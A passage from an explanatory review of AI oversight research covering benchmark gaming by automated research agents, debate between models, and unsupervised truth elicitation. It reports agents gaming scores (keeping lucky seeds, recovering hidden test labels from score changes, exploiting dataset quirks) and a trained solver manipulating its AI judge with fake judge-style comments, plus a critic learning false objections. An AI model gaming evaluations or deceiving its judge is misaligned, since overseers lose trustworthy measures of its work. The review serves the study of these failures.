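### The shortcuts the agents found

The agents also found several ways to raise PGR without solving the problem, two of which exploited the datasets. The mathematics data contained several proposed solutions to each question, and the most common answer was usually correct. One agent had the student choose that answer, which made the supervisor irrelevant.

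For the code data, the researchers had taken programs from several language models so that no single model's style would bias the data. But an agent grouped the programs by which model had probably written them, and exploited the differences in how many correct programs each group contained. The researchers had already balanced correct and incorrect programs at each level of difficulty to prevent a different shortcut.

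Agents also wrote and ran tests for the programs. Testing is a sensible way to check whether a program works, but it bypasses both the supervisor and the student, and it would not help on tasks where no such test exists.

Other tricks exploited the scoring service. In an extreme case, an agent trained models with many random seeds, kept the one that scored best and used it to train the next generation, so that lucky results built on one another. Agents also used changes in the score to recover the true label of each of the five test questions they were least sure of.

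*AIRA_2* (2026), a paper on AI agents that enter machine-learning competitions, attributes the gap between validation and test scores to similar causes: agents game the scores they report, and they use the same data to guide the search and to pick the final entry. It cites earlier experiments in which picking the final entry by test score instead of validation score raised the medal rate by 9 to 13 percentage points, which gives some idea of how often the entry that looks best is not the best available.

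Wen's team hadn't predicted any of these tricks, and when the team blocked some, the agents found others. Limiting submissions helped only when the limit was about ten across hundreds of hours of work. With any practical limit, the agents submitted more carefully but still used the same tricks.

Anthropic says it detected and disqualified the entries that cheated. The dataset shortcuts in mathematics and code could not have inflated the chat score, but the tricks with seeds and leaked labels could have, because chat used the same scoring service. The best reason to think these tricks don't explain the chat result is that the top method still scored 0.94 when transferred to mathematics, where leaked labels for chat questions are useless.

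### Why the out-of-distribution test missed them

Wen and colleagues built an out-of-distribution test for each task, which is the usual way to expose a shortcut, but these tests did not expose the dataset shortcuts. Methods that exploited patterns in the data also did well on the out-of-distribution tests for both mathematics and code.

The shortcuts probably worked on the held-out data because they relied on patterns in the solutions, and the test changed the problems. The mathematics problems came from a different competition and the programming problems were harder, but if the same process produced the solutions, it also reproduced those patterns. The most common answer to a competition problem will usually be right as long as the models that wrote the solutions reach the right answer more often than any particular wrong one. A model that writes better programs than its rivals on medium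 problems will probably also do so on hard ones. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) gives a similar explanation, that the shortcuts fitted the held-out data as well as the training data, so a high score could result from either a good search or a flawed test.

A held-out test can expose overfitting when it changes what the method was fitted to. In *cua-speedrun* (2026), a coding agent looked for a way to predict a model's score on 107 computer-use tasks from only 32 of them. It developed 34 candidate methods using the results of six models. During the search, the measured error on those models fell from 2.43 percentage points to 0.01. On a seventh model, whose results the researchers had withheld, the error rose from 3.90 to 4.00. The agent had fitted its methods to the first six models, and a test on new tasks with those same models might not have revealed this.

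A test without the mathematics shortcut would have only one solution to each problem, or would include many problems whose most common answer is wrong. A test without the code shortcut would have equal numbers of right and wrong programs from each model. But researchers can only design such tests for shortcuts they already suspect. A cruder check that avoids this limitation is to replace the supervisor's labels with random ones. A method that picks the most common answer would score just as well as before, which would show that it wasn't learning from the supervisor.

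Wen and colleagues recommend having agents tune on several domains and datasets, and researchers test the results on entirely new ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite the study as an example of early automation, in which agents optimise a measure while people judge whether the results generalise or only exploit the measure. They worry that this judgement will get harder, because the errors left after heavy optimisation are the ones reviewers are least likely to catch. The shortcuts in Wen and colleagues' study were easy to understand once found, but the standard test did not reveal them.

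### Whether complexity is a warning sign

If a long search overfits by adding tricks until the method fits a single dataset, as people often suspect, a reader might recognise an overfitted method by its complexity. Wen and colleagues looked for this pattern using three measures of complexity: a rating from Claude, the number of lines of code, and the number of lines in a simplified outline of the method. Complexity and PGR rose together early in the search, but later PGR kept rising while complexity hardly changed.

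So the later gains did not come from piling on more tricks. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), a later study from Anthropic researchers, likewise found that complex methods scored higher mainly because they came later in the search. This is mildly reassuring, but a method can overfit without getting longer, for example through the choice of a luckier seed or a threshold changed to suit the test questions.

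There is a good theoretical reason to prefer simple methods. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) examines why AI research agents often overfit less than expected when they repeatedly check their work against the same validation set, and its title suggests that short descriptions are the explanation. Because there are fewer short methods than long ones, a search among them is less likely to find one that suits a particular set of examples by luck, and short methods also have less room to encode quirks of those examples.

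But that argument is about methods that do well by chance on a particular sample. It doesn't rule out a shortcut that works across the whole source, and the paper draws its training and validation data from the same source. "Choose the most common answer" is about as short as a method can be, and it was one of the worst such shortcuts. The method with the probe, the evolution strategy and 16 seeds is far more complicated, but it at least uses the supervisor's labels and the student's knowledge.

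Wen and colleagues compared complexity only with PGR on chat, the data the agents were tuning on. To test whether complexity predicts overfitting, they would need to compare it with how much PGR each method loses on new data, but they tried only two methods on mathematics and code.

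## Debate between AI systems: strong on hidden-text questions, mixed elsewhere

Debate is meant to produce better labels than the flawed ones that weak-to-strong training relies on. Two copies of a capable AI model argue for different answers to a question, and a weaker judge, either a person or another model, decides which answer is right. Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed this in 2018. They hoped that lies would be harder to defend than to expose, so that a judge could settle questions too difficult for the judge to answer alone. If so, models trained to win debates would learn to tell the truth, because that is how they would win.

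The evidence for debate is much stronger when the judge lacks a document than when the judge lacks skill.

### Debate, consultancy and direct answering

In the usual experiment, one debater has to argue for the right answer and the other for a wrong one. They write their arguments at the same time, read each other's, and reply over a fixed number of rounds. The judge then reads the transcript and chooses an answer.

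Researchers test whether debate helps the judge by comparing it with other setups. In direct answering, the judge sees only the question and the possible answers. In consultancy, a single model argues for one answer and the judge can ask it questions. Experimenters usually assign the consultant the wrong answer half the time. In open consultancy, the consultant argues for whichever answer it picks as correct.

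The two kinds of consultancy can give very different scores. Suppose a judge believes everything the consultant says. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, the judge scores 50%. If the consultant chooses which answer to defend and picks the right one 88% of the time, the judge scores 88%.

### QuALITY and the hidden story

Most of the early positive results came from QuALITY, a set of reading-comprehension questions about long texts. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, used its questions about old science-fiction stories. They kept only the questions that every reader with unlimited time had answered correctly and most readers with 45 seconds had got wrong. For each question, they offered the right answer and the most tempting wrong one.

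Only the debaters, not the judge, could read the story. They could quote from it, and a program marked a quotation as verified if it matched the text exactly. To make the debaters more persuasive, the researchers had them write 16 versions of each argument and used the one most likely to convince a model playing the judge.

| Judge | Answering alone | Consultancy | Debate | With the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|
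| GPT-4-Turbo | 48% | 54% | 76% | 93% |
| People | 60% | 78% | 88% | About 89% or higher |

For GPT-4-Turbo, debate closed about 60% of the gap in accuracy between answering alone and reading the story. The human figures are less directly comparable because people remember stories, so each experiment needed new ones. People's 60% accuracy when answering alone comes from a separate set of 24 questions, and their accuracy with the story comes from earlier research.

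Khan and colleagues also found that judges became more accurate when debaters were more persuasive, but less accurate when consultants were more persuasive. This matters for training because developers can reward a model for persuading a judge even when they don't know the correct answers. But the comparison is somewhat unfair to consultancy. Julian Michael, who has worked on several debate experiments, noted in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the AI judge believed the consultant about 90% of the time.

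In earlier experiments on QuALITY, hiding the text from the judge was not always enough to make debate useful. Short debates between people did not make judges significantly more accurate, and a later team got good results with skilled human debaters but not with GPT-4. Researchers still use the dataset. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (2025), for example, has debaters argue about QuALITY texts that the judge can't see.

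### The datasets tried before QuALITY

Khan and colleagues had first tried other datasets, as they explain in an appendix. They used GPT-4 as both debater and judge, and gave both roles the same information. On ten benchmarks, including the exam questions in MMLU, the judge usually did worse after a debate than GPT-4 did without one. The only exception was TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

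The researchers tested whether debate would do better on questions that are hard for GPT-4, using the science questions in GPQA. The debaters lacked the knowledge to build a persuasive case. The researchers also had a weaker model, Claude 2, judge debates between GPT-4 debaters. On tasks such as MMLU, Claude 2 did no better as a judge than when it answered alone.

Dan Valentine, one of the paper's authors, later wrote in a forum discussion that the team had spent only a few weeks on these tasks before moving to QuALITY, and had not trained any models for them. Valentine therefore didn't consider the failures strong evidence against debate. Valentine would think less of debate if debates between GPT-5-class models did not help a GPT-4 judge on tasks where GPT-5 does far better than GPT-4 alone.

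Khan and colleagues prefer QuALITY because a judge who can't see the story has to rely on the debaters instead of prior knowledge of the subject, and because a long story contains plausible evidence for both answers. On MMLU, a model that had to defend a wrong answer often conceded or admitted to errors in its argument, probably because its training had encouraged honesty. These concessions help the judge, but they don't show how well the judge would do against a model that argued as hard as it could for the wrong answer.

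These reasons are sensible, but trying datasets until a technique works is a form of hill-climbing, so the gain might have been specific to QuALITY. If debate helped because the text was hidden from the judge, it should also help on other datasets with hidden text, and help less where the judge can see everything.

### Nine tasks and several baselines

Kenton and colleagues tested debate in 2024 on nine tasks, with 128 questions from each. Gemini 1.5 Pro was the debater. The judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro and three weaker models: Gemini 1.0 Pro, GPT-3.5 and Gemma 7B.

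Three of the nine tasks had a text that the judge could not see: a set of yes-or-no questions about Wikipedia articles, the version of GPQA with an expert's explanation, and QuALITY. In five others, nothing was hidden from the judge: MMLU, TruthfulQA, ordinary GPQA, logic puzzles, and school mathematics problems with solutions written as code. The ninth used questions with images, which everyone could see.

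On the hidden-text tasks, every judge except Gemma 7B did better with debate than alone. These experiments used different debaters than Khan and colleagues did and included two datasets other than QuALITY, so the original gain was not limited to that dataset.

On questions without hidden text, the results varied by judge. GPT-3.5 did better with debate than alone (p = 0.037), which is weak evidence given how many comparisons the researchers made. Gemini 1.0 Pro showed no significant difference. Gemma 7B did worse with debate, perhaps because it was too weak to follow the arguments. Gemini 1.5 Pro also did worse, but it was no weaker than the debaters and so had less to learn from them. Debate made no significant difference on the image questions.

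By the definitions used for other techniques, this makes debate conditional rather than overfitted, at least when nobody trains the debaters or the judge. But someone who reads only one of the comparisons could come away with almost any view of it:

| Debate compared with | Text hidden from the judge | Nothing hidden |
|---|---|---|
| A consultant with an assigned side | Better | Better |
| The judge answering alone | Better for three judges of four | Mixed |
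| A consultant who picks a side | Less accurate overall | Equal for the strongest judge, worse for weaker ones |
| The judge reading the text | Worse | Does not apply |

Debate beat ordinary consultancy on all nine tasks, but consultancy is easy to beat, as Kenton and colleagues acknowledge, because the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. Direct answering, in which the judge has no help, is a more demanding comparison, and a protocol that uses two copies of a stronger model ought to do better than that.

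For the third comparison, the researchers also let one of the debaters choose its side. The model chose the right answer on 88% of the hidden-text questions and 84% of the text questions with nothing hidden. A trusting judge therefore does well with open consultancy, which beat this version of debate on the hidden-text tasks.

For training, it also matters whether judges catch the stronger model's mistakes, which overall accuracy doesn't measure. A judge who always agrees with the consultant rewards its wrong answers as much as its right ones. After a debate, judges were much better than after a consultancy at noticing when the stronger model had chosen the wrong answer, but they did somewhat worse when it had chosen correctly. The better protocol depends on how often the stronger model is wrong and how much harm its uncorrected mistakes would do.

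### Missing information and missing skill

A verified quotation gives the judge part of the missing document. In one of Khan and colleagues' debates, the question was how a story's narrator regards Gorb, a man who seems to be posing as an alien to get a job. One debater quoted the narrator saying "I wasn't buying it". A judge who has never seen the story can understand that remark, and the program confirms that it appears in the story.

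The quotations matter more than the arguments around them. When Khan and colleagues gave GPT-4-Turbo only the arguments, its accuracy fell, because the dishonest side could more easily make things up. It did better with only the quotations than with both quotations and arguments, so the arguments evidently helped the dishonest side more than the honest one.

A debater can still mislead with quotations by leaving out passages that count against its answer, but its opponent can supply them. Khan and colleagues studied the cases in which human judges chose the wrong answer. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge had failed to get crucial evidence from a dishonest consultant. In debates, the most common problem was that the honest debater had chosen its quotations badly, as it had in 67% of the mistakes.

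A judge who lacks skill rather than information may not recognise a faulty step in an argument even when a debater points to it. In the logic puzzles that Kenton and colleagues used, the judge can see every premise, such as "Fae is a cat", and two chains of reasoning, one of them faulty. The researchers read 12 debates on these puzzles that Gemini 1.5 Pro had judged wrongly. In 11, the judge had made its own logical error, often after the honest debater had identified the flaw in the opposing argument.

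Neither Khan and colleagues nor Kenton and colleagues found that longer debates made AI judges more accurate. In theory, more rounds should help, because the debaters can narrow a disagreement down to a step simple enough for the judge to check. Much of the appeal of debate is that the honest debater can answer its opponent, but this did little to improve the judges' accuracy in these experiments.

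Future AI systems will probably differ from their human overseers in reasoning and knowledge as well as in what they have read, so a test with a hidden story covers only part of the problem. The test is still relevant to real oversight, because a supervisor with no time to read thousands of pages of an AI agent's logs is in much the same position as a judge who can't see the story, and quotations from the logs would be easy to verify.

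### When a critic helps a judge who can see everything

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, looked for conditions under which debate helps even when nothing is hidden from the judge. In their version, a stronger model writes a solution and argues for it. Another copy of that model acts as a critic, saying whether it agrees and why. A weaker judge then decides whether the solution is right. They compared this with open consultancy, in which the judge hears only from the model that wrote the solution.

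They used 976 competitive programming problems and the 120 puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must work out the rule that turns one grid into another. They measured the judge by macro-F1, a score out of 100 that gives equal weight to how well the judge identifies right solutions and wrong ones.

| Debater | Judge | Task | Change in the judge's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | Code | +14.0 |
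| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | +14.0 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | +15.7 |
| gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | Code | +1.4 (not significant) |
| Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | Code | −0.2 (not significant) |

In the first three pairs, the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked what the critic said. In the last two pairs, the critic and judge were about equally good at telling them apart, and the judge did less checking of its own when it had a critic. For example, among the correct verdicts that Elasky and colleagues reviewed, gpt-oss-20B worked through the problem itself in 67% to 82% of those it reached without a critic, but in only 16% to 31% of those it reached with one.

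The debaters in all five pairs were better at checking solutions than at writing them, but debate made no difference for two of the pairs. Being better at checking was therefore not enough for debate to help.

The condition is plausible, but it comes from the same five pairs it explains, and the pairs that benefited were also the most capable. The size of the gains is also uncertain, since the first gain in the table fell from 14.0 to 7.3 points when the judge had a simpler prompt.

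Testing whether the critic is better than the judge requires knowing which solutions are right. It is easier to read transcripts to see whether the judge does any checking, and this might rule out some critic-judge pairs in advance.

A reader of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, a forum post about the same research, objected that the setup was a "scaffolded grader" rather than an adversarial debate. The researchers agreed that it was not adversarial. The critic was free to give its actual assessment, and in the three successful pairs the judge was about as accurate as the critic. This shows that a weak judge can use good advice from a stronger model, but not that it could resist a model that was trying to win.

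Most of the benefit came from the critic's first statement, and removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. One independent critique may therefore be as useful as a full debate for labelling answers, while using less compute.

The choice of dataset mattered here too. In the forum post, the researchers say they dropped some datasets because too many of the answers labeled correct were wrong, and others because their models already scored as high as the labels allowed. Neither reason depends on whether debate worked, so there is less cause to worry that they kept only the datasets where debate did well. But the results cover only tasks that are hard for the models and have reliable answers.

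### People and models as judges

People may judge debates differently from models. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) analysed 507 human judgments from five experiments. The questions were about scientific and technical developments that most people know little about, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Claude Opus 4.5 argued both sides, and the debates used no hidden text or verified quotations.

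The researchers first asked each person for an answer, and chose participants so that about half began with a false belief about the general topic. In the experiment with a single judge and an ordinary debate, accuracy rose from 41.3% before the debate to 57.6% after it (p = 0.028). In the consultancy experiment, accuracy did not change significantly (51.3% before, 48.8% after).

The improvement is encouraging, but the final score is not much above the 50% expected from guessing. The people who read debates also started below 50%, so their score would have tended to rise even if they had changed their answers at random. The consultancy group did not start below 50%, so it lacked this advantage. Its final score was about nine points lower than the debate group's, but the percentages imply that each group had fewer than a hundred people, so a difference of that size could easily be chance.

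Combining several judges' answers by vote, with more weight for confident judges, raised accuracy from 45.8% to 65.3%. Group discussion after the debate added almost nothing.

Debate had mixed effects on the accuracy of AI judges. Without any instruction about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% before the debate to 90.4% after it, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a drop that was not quite statistically significant. Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller model, fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. When a prompt told Sonnet 4 to hold a false belief about the topic, its accuracy was 13% before the debate and 8% after it.

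Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it provides information the judge lacks, and less when it has to change a belief the judge already holds. Most of these facts were probably in the models' training data, while the people had not seen them. If this explanation is right, debate helps judges who don't know the relevant facts, as it helped judges who couldn't read the hidden stories. But they proposed it after seeing the results, and people differ from AI judges in many ways besides knowledge.

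### Training the judge and the debaters

Supporters of debate have two main replies to the mixed results. One is that the judges have never learned to judge debates. Kenton and colleagues pointed out in 2024 that developers train and select chat models largely for their ability to answer questions directly. This gives direct answering an advantage, while judging a debate may be an unfamiliar task.

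There is some evidence that training improves judges. When Khan and colleagues trained GPT-3.5 on the correct verdicts for 569 debates between people, it became about as good a judge as Claude 2.1, a stronger model. With training, the judges that stopped checking solutions in Elasky and colleagues' study might also learn to keep checking them. *Anthropic Fall 2023 Debate Progress Update* (2023) includes training a judge in its plan, using questions whose answers the experimenters know. However, a judge trained this way could learn shortcuts that fail on other questions.

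The other reply is that these experiments didn't test the original proposal, which was to train models through debate. They asked existing models to act as debaters. A model that gains little from one transcript might gain a lot from training on thousands of debates in which lies tend to lose.

*Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024) provided early support for debate. Training a model to debate against copies of itself raised judge accuracy by 4 percentage points. But this study, too, used QuALITY with a text hidden from the judge, so it didn't show whether training would help a judge who lacked skill rather than access to the text.

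*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026) tested debate on competition mathematics with nothing hidden. RLAIF, or reinforcement learning from AI feedback, trains a model to produce answers that an AI judge approves of. Reward hacking happens when the model learns to exploit the judge's mistakes, so its reward rises while its answers get worse.

The researchers trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as judge. In ordinary RLAIF, the judge saw only the solution. In debate, a second copy of the model criticised the solution first. The solver's reward was the share of eight verdicts in its favour, and the critic received the rest, so six favourable verdicts gave the solver 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers used correct answers only to measure the results, not for training.

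With ordinary RLAIF, the solver learned to manipulate the judge by adding comments to its solutions that seemed to come from the judge or the critic. About 90% of its solutions had such comments by 30% of the way through training. Rewards kept rising while accuracy fell. With debate, the judge's verdicts remained reliable for much longer and accuracy stayed close to its peak, so the choice of when to stop training mattered less.

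The gain in peak accuracy was smaller. The solver reached 74.7% with debate, 72.6% with ordinary RLAIF and 77.3% when trained on the correct answers. Kenton and colleagues report that debate recovered 45% of the gap between ordinary RLAIF and training on the correct answers, but that gap was less than five percentage points.

Slower training may also explain some of the delay in reward hacking. Debate used a learning rate four times lower to keep training stable, and only about half of each batch trained the solver to write solutions. Another experiment makes it less likely that slower training explains the whole delay. With a weaker judge, which had no private reasoning and could give only short replies, debate held up better when the solver could give a rebuttal. Both versions were debates, so the difference probably comes from the extra turn. With the normal judge, the rebuttal made no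 difference.

These results support the second reply, at least in mathematics. Debate was useful during training on a task where the judge could see everything, though earlier tests without training might have led someone to give up on it. The results provide little evidence about the first reply, because the researchers never trained the judge. The judge may have been a bottleneck, since a critic trained with the correct answers learned to recognise wrong solutions accurately, but a critic rewarded for convincing the judge of the truth improved only slowly.

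The success also depended on limiting the length of the critic's replies. In early trials, the critic wrote longer and longer replies and soon won almost every debate, because the judge favoured length. A limit of up to 150 words stopped this, but it also left the critic less room to explain subtle errors. The researchers think that without such restrictions, debate training would normally teach models to exploit the judge. They describe a study by Wells and colleagues from the same year, in which debate training also made answers to mathematics problems more accurate, but the critic learned to deceive the judge with false objections.

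Even without knowing the correct answers, developers can see that a critic is winning almost every debate. But they need those answers to check whether a word limit has made the verdicts more accurate.

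## Eliciting truth without labels: what happens when the dataset is less tidy

Debate still needs a judge who can tell which side is right. Two other approaches try to work without anyone who can answer the hard questions. In easy-to-hard generalisation, people label only the questions they can label reliably, train a model on those, and hope it will also do well on harder ones. In unsupervised elicitation, they use no correct labels. They assume the model already represents which answers are true, and look for that knowledge in its activations or predictions.

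Both approaches do well on standard benchmarks. But Canavan and colleagues argue that these benchmarks tend to share three convenient properties: truth is the feature that stands out most, the labels are balanced, and every question has an answer. They built datasets that each lacked one of these properties, and no method they tried was reliable on them.

### Training on easy questions

Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2024), in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Easy Training Data for Hard Tasks*, tested easy-to-hard generalisation on four sets of questions, including school science and mathematics word problems. They compared three versions of the same model on the hard questions: one trained on easy questions, one trained on hard questions, and one with no training. Their measure was the supervision gap recovered:

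SGR = (easy − untrained) / (hard − untrained)

Suppose the model gets 50% of the hard questions right with no training, 58% after easy training and 60% after hard training. Easy training adds 8 points and hard training adds 10, so SGR is 0.8. Unlike PGR, SGR uses the strong model's score without training as its baseline. Hase and colleagues usually found an SGR between 0.7 and 1. They suggest that easy examples draw out knowledge the model already has, however difficult the question. They also saw signs that the benefit shrinks when the gap between easy and hard is large.

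Kordi, Nayak and colleagues (2025) got less encouraging results in *Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels*. They used the answers of thousands of language models to estimate how hard each question was, split each of six datasets into ten levels of difficulty, and trained models on one level at a time. Training helped most on neighbouring levels. When the training and test levels were far apart, training sometimes made the model worse.

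The two groups mostly measured difficulty in different ways. Hase and colleagues relied mainly on human measures, such as school grade, and Kordi and colleagues found that these have little to do with what models find hard. Human measures are closer to the intended use, since oversight depends on which questions people can label. But Hase and colleagues also tried one model-based measure and still found good transfer, so the choice of measure can't explain the whole disagreement.

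### Contrast-consistent search

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS), the best-known unsupervised method. The AI agents in Anthropic's automated search later reused CCS to compare chat replies.

CCS starts with a yes-or-no question, such as "Are cats mammals?", and makes two texts from it, one with the answer "Yes" and one with the answer "No". It records the model's activations at the end of each text. From each "Yes" activation it subtracts the average of all the "Yes" activations, and it does the same for "No", so that the probe can't just detect which word came last. It then trains a linear probe to turn each activation into a probability that the text is true. If p⁺ is the probability for the "Yes" text and p⁻ the probability for the "No" text, training tries to minimise:

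loss = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is small when the two probabilities add up to 1, as they should for a statement and its negation. The second is small when at least one of the two is close to 0, which rewards confidence. Here is the loss for four possible pairs of outputs on the question about cats:

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
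| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

The second and third rows show why the method needs both terms. A probe that always gave 0.5 would satisfy the first term, and a probe that always gave 0 would satisfy the second. CCS answers the question by averaging p⁺ and 1 − p⁻. This gives 0.85 in the first row, so the answer is "Yes", and 0.15 in the last row, so the answer is "No". Both rows have the same loss, so the loss doesn't determine which end of the scale means "true". Burns and colleagues reported whichever direction was more accurate, which requires labels, though they also describe a way to choose without any.

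"Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision" tested Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), which trains a probe without labels, on ten datasets. Averaged over five models, CCS was right 71.2% of the time, compared with 67.2% for asking the model directly and 83.7% for a probe trained with labels. When the prompt began with wrongly answered questions, the accuracy of one model's direct answers fell from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS stayed above 80%. A CCS probe trained on one dataset also tended to work on the others, even when the answer words changed from "Yes" and "No" to "Positive" and "Negative".

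That is better evidence of transfer than many techniques have, but Burns and colleagues had reduced every question in the ten datasets to two possible answers and balanced the labels. They also tried principal component analysis (PCA), which finds the direction in which the differences between paired activations vary most. It did nearly as well as CCS, at 70.1%. They took this as a sign that truth is salient in the model's activations. But a method that relies on salience will not find truth in datasets where another feature stands out more.

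### Other features that fit the loss

Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that a probe can minimize the CCS loss without tracking truth. For example, a probe could give p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 when a question has an even number of words, and the reverse when the number is odd. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and one of them is always 0, so the loss is 0, the best possible score. The same argument works for any other yes-or-no property of the questions.

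The proof shows that such a probe would score perfectly, but a linear probe might not be able to represent it, or training might never find it. So Farquhar and colleagues ran experiments to see what CCS finds in practice.

They first added either "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of prompts about film reviews. Every unsupervised method they tried fell to chance accuracy at telling positive reviews from negative ones. PCA and a clustering method sorted the reviews by the added word, and so did many of the CCS probes, some with 100% accuracy.

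Real datasets don't contain random words like these, so the next experiment used something more natural. Each prompt included an expert's opinion that the review was positive or negative, again chosen at random. The probes predicted the expert's opinion rather than the review's sentiment. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a probe might only detect whether the expert's word matched the one at the end of the text, rather than represent her opinion as such.

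In a third experiment, the prompt included examples in which the character gave wrong answers about companies, because she disliked capitalism, and right answers about everything else. It never gave her opinion on the item in question. Almost half of the CCS probes then gave the wrong answers she would have given about companies, though they differed from the other probes only in their random starting values. PCA and clustering mostly kept giving the right answers.

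Prompt wording mattered even without a planted distraction. On TruthfulQA, accuracy was higher when the prompt told the reader to interpret each question literally. Mallen and colleagues found a larger effect in one of their models trained to make errors for Bob. The PGR of CCS fell from 0.67 with a single prompt format to −0.01 when the format varied from question to question, while that of a probe trained with labels on the same pairs of texts fell only from 0.87 to 0.83. Ending every prompt with the same question brought CCS back up to 0.52.

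An unsupervised method is attractive mainly because it can train on difficult examples that nobody can label. Mallen and colleagues also tested whether CCS benefits from this. Across all their models, its average PGR on Bob's hard questions was 0.54 when it trained only on Alice's easy ones, which people could have labelled, and 0.15 when it trained on all the questions.

One response is to remove the distracting features, as Laurito, Maiya and colleagues proposed in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024). Their method sorts the activations into clusters and normalises each cluster separately, so that whatever divides the clusters has less influence on the probe. Canavan and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems with an added opinion and found no appreciable improvement.

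Another response is to look for more ways that knowledge is consistent. Farquhar and colleagues doubt this will be enough. Language models predict text written by many kinds of people, so they probably represent what different people believe, and one person's beliefs can be just as consistent as the truth.

### Internal coherence maximisation

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, use the model's predictions instead of its activations. Their method, internal coherence maximisation (ICM), looks for a set of labels that fit together. It gives each set a score:

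score = α × (mutual predictability) − (number of contradictions)

To measure mutual predictability, the method hides one label at a time, shows the model all the others, and records the probability the model gives the hidden one. It then adds up the logarithms of these probabilities. The number α sets the weight of this sum relative to the contradictions.

Wen and colleagues give an example with two pairs of opposite statements. One pair is about whether lying or honesty is more harmless, and the other is about whether hacking unit tests or writing correct code is more harmless. Each pair must contain one true and one false statement, which leaves four possible sets of labels. The model can predict the labels best when honesty and correct code are labeled as more harmless, because those labels fit a single concept of harmlessness that it has already learned. This also avoids the problem of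 a probe that gets true and false backwards, since the model has learned what the words "true" and "false" mean.

Trying every set of labels would take far too long. ICM starts with about eight random labels, then repeatedly picks an example, gives it the label to which the model assigns the highest probability, and fixes any contradictions. It keeps the change if the score rises, and occasionally if the score falls, which helps the search escape a bad start.

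The table compares models finetuned on different labels, and CCS probes on the same tasks.

| Task | CCS | ICM labels | Comparison labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K: is the solution right? | 67.0% | 77.0% | 78.1% (correct labels) |
| TruthfulQA: is the answer true? | 63.0% | 90.9% | 92.0% (correct labels) |
| Alpaca: which reply is better? | 53.0% | 68.0% | 65.5% (one person's label per item) |

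Wen and colleagues also trained a reward model on ICM labels and used it to train an assistant based on Claude 4 Sonnet. On average, the assistant scored about as well as one trained with human labels. It did better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and code.

They then built a task on which ICM had to fail. They made pairs of poems for an imagined reader who always preferred the one that mentioned the sun, but told the model only to judge which poem was better. ICM did no better than guessing. Nothing in the model or the unlabelled poems could reveal a private taste, so this isn't really a fault in the search. It shows that ICM can only draw out concepts that are already salient to the model. The search would presumably still return labels that fitted together well, based on some other idea of a good poem.

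### How much the benchmarks prove

Much simpler methods do almost as well on the same data, so the results in the table are weaker evidence than they look. *Eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* (Shrivastava, Qi and colleagues) reports that putting a few examples with random labels in the prompt closed 53% to 93% of the gap between no examples and many correctly labelled ones. This is presumably because even wrongly labelled examples show the model what kind of task it is doing. A slightly better method asks the model for labels, removes contradictions, puts the results in the next prompt and repeats. It closed 83% to 100% of the gap.

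These results came from about 2,000 training examples. With about 30,000, training on correct labels improved accuracy by roughly 10 percentage points, but the simple methods gained less, and some fell to near chance. Shrivastava and colleagues didn't test ICM at this size. They suggest that long training on correct labels teaches the model something new, so methods that only draw out existing knowledge can't match it.

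They also found that the TruthfulQA result depended partly on information from the answer key. The rule for spotting contradictions revealed which answers to a question shared the same true label. For example, one question asks for the biggest city in Europe that doesn't host the national government. London, Rome, Moscow and Saint Petersburg all count as false answers, and the rule required them to have the same label. A model that was confident London was false would therefore get the other three right as well.

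Shrivastava and colleagues also had trouble reproducing ICM. On Alpaca, its label accuracy rose to about 75%, then fell to about 46% before it had finished labelling 256 examples, even though they had confirmed with the original team that their settings were the same. However, one member of that team had replicated the original findings with separate code and another model, so the method may work but be fragile.

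### When truth is not the most salient feature

Canavan and colleagues tested CCS, PCA and a simple prompting method like the one above. They used the prompting method instead of ICM because it required far less compute. Their easy-to-hard method was a probe trained on labelled statements about which of two numbers is larger. All the models were pretrained Llama 3.1 models with no further training.

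They began with pairs of solutions to GSM8K problems, one right and one wrong, and added a distraction to one solution in each pair at random:

- **Agreement:** the prompt says that a professor gave the same answer as this solution. Most methods lost more than 10 percentage points of accuracy.
- **Punctuation:** the solution has extra exclamation marks and other punctuation. Most methods stayed within 5 points of their original accuracy.
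- **Tense:** the solution is in the past or future tense. Most stayed within 2 points.

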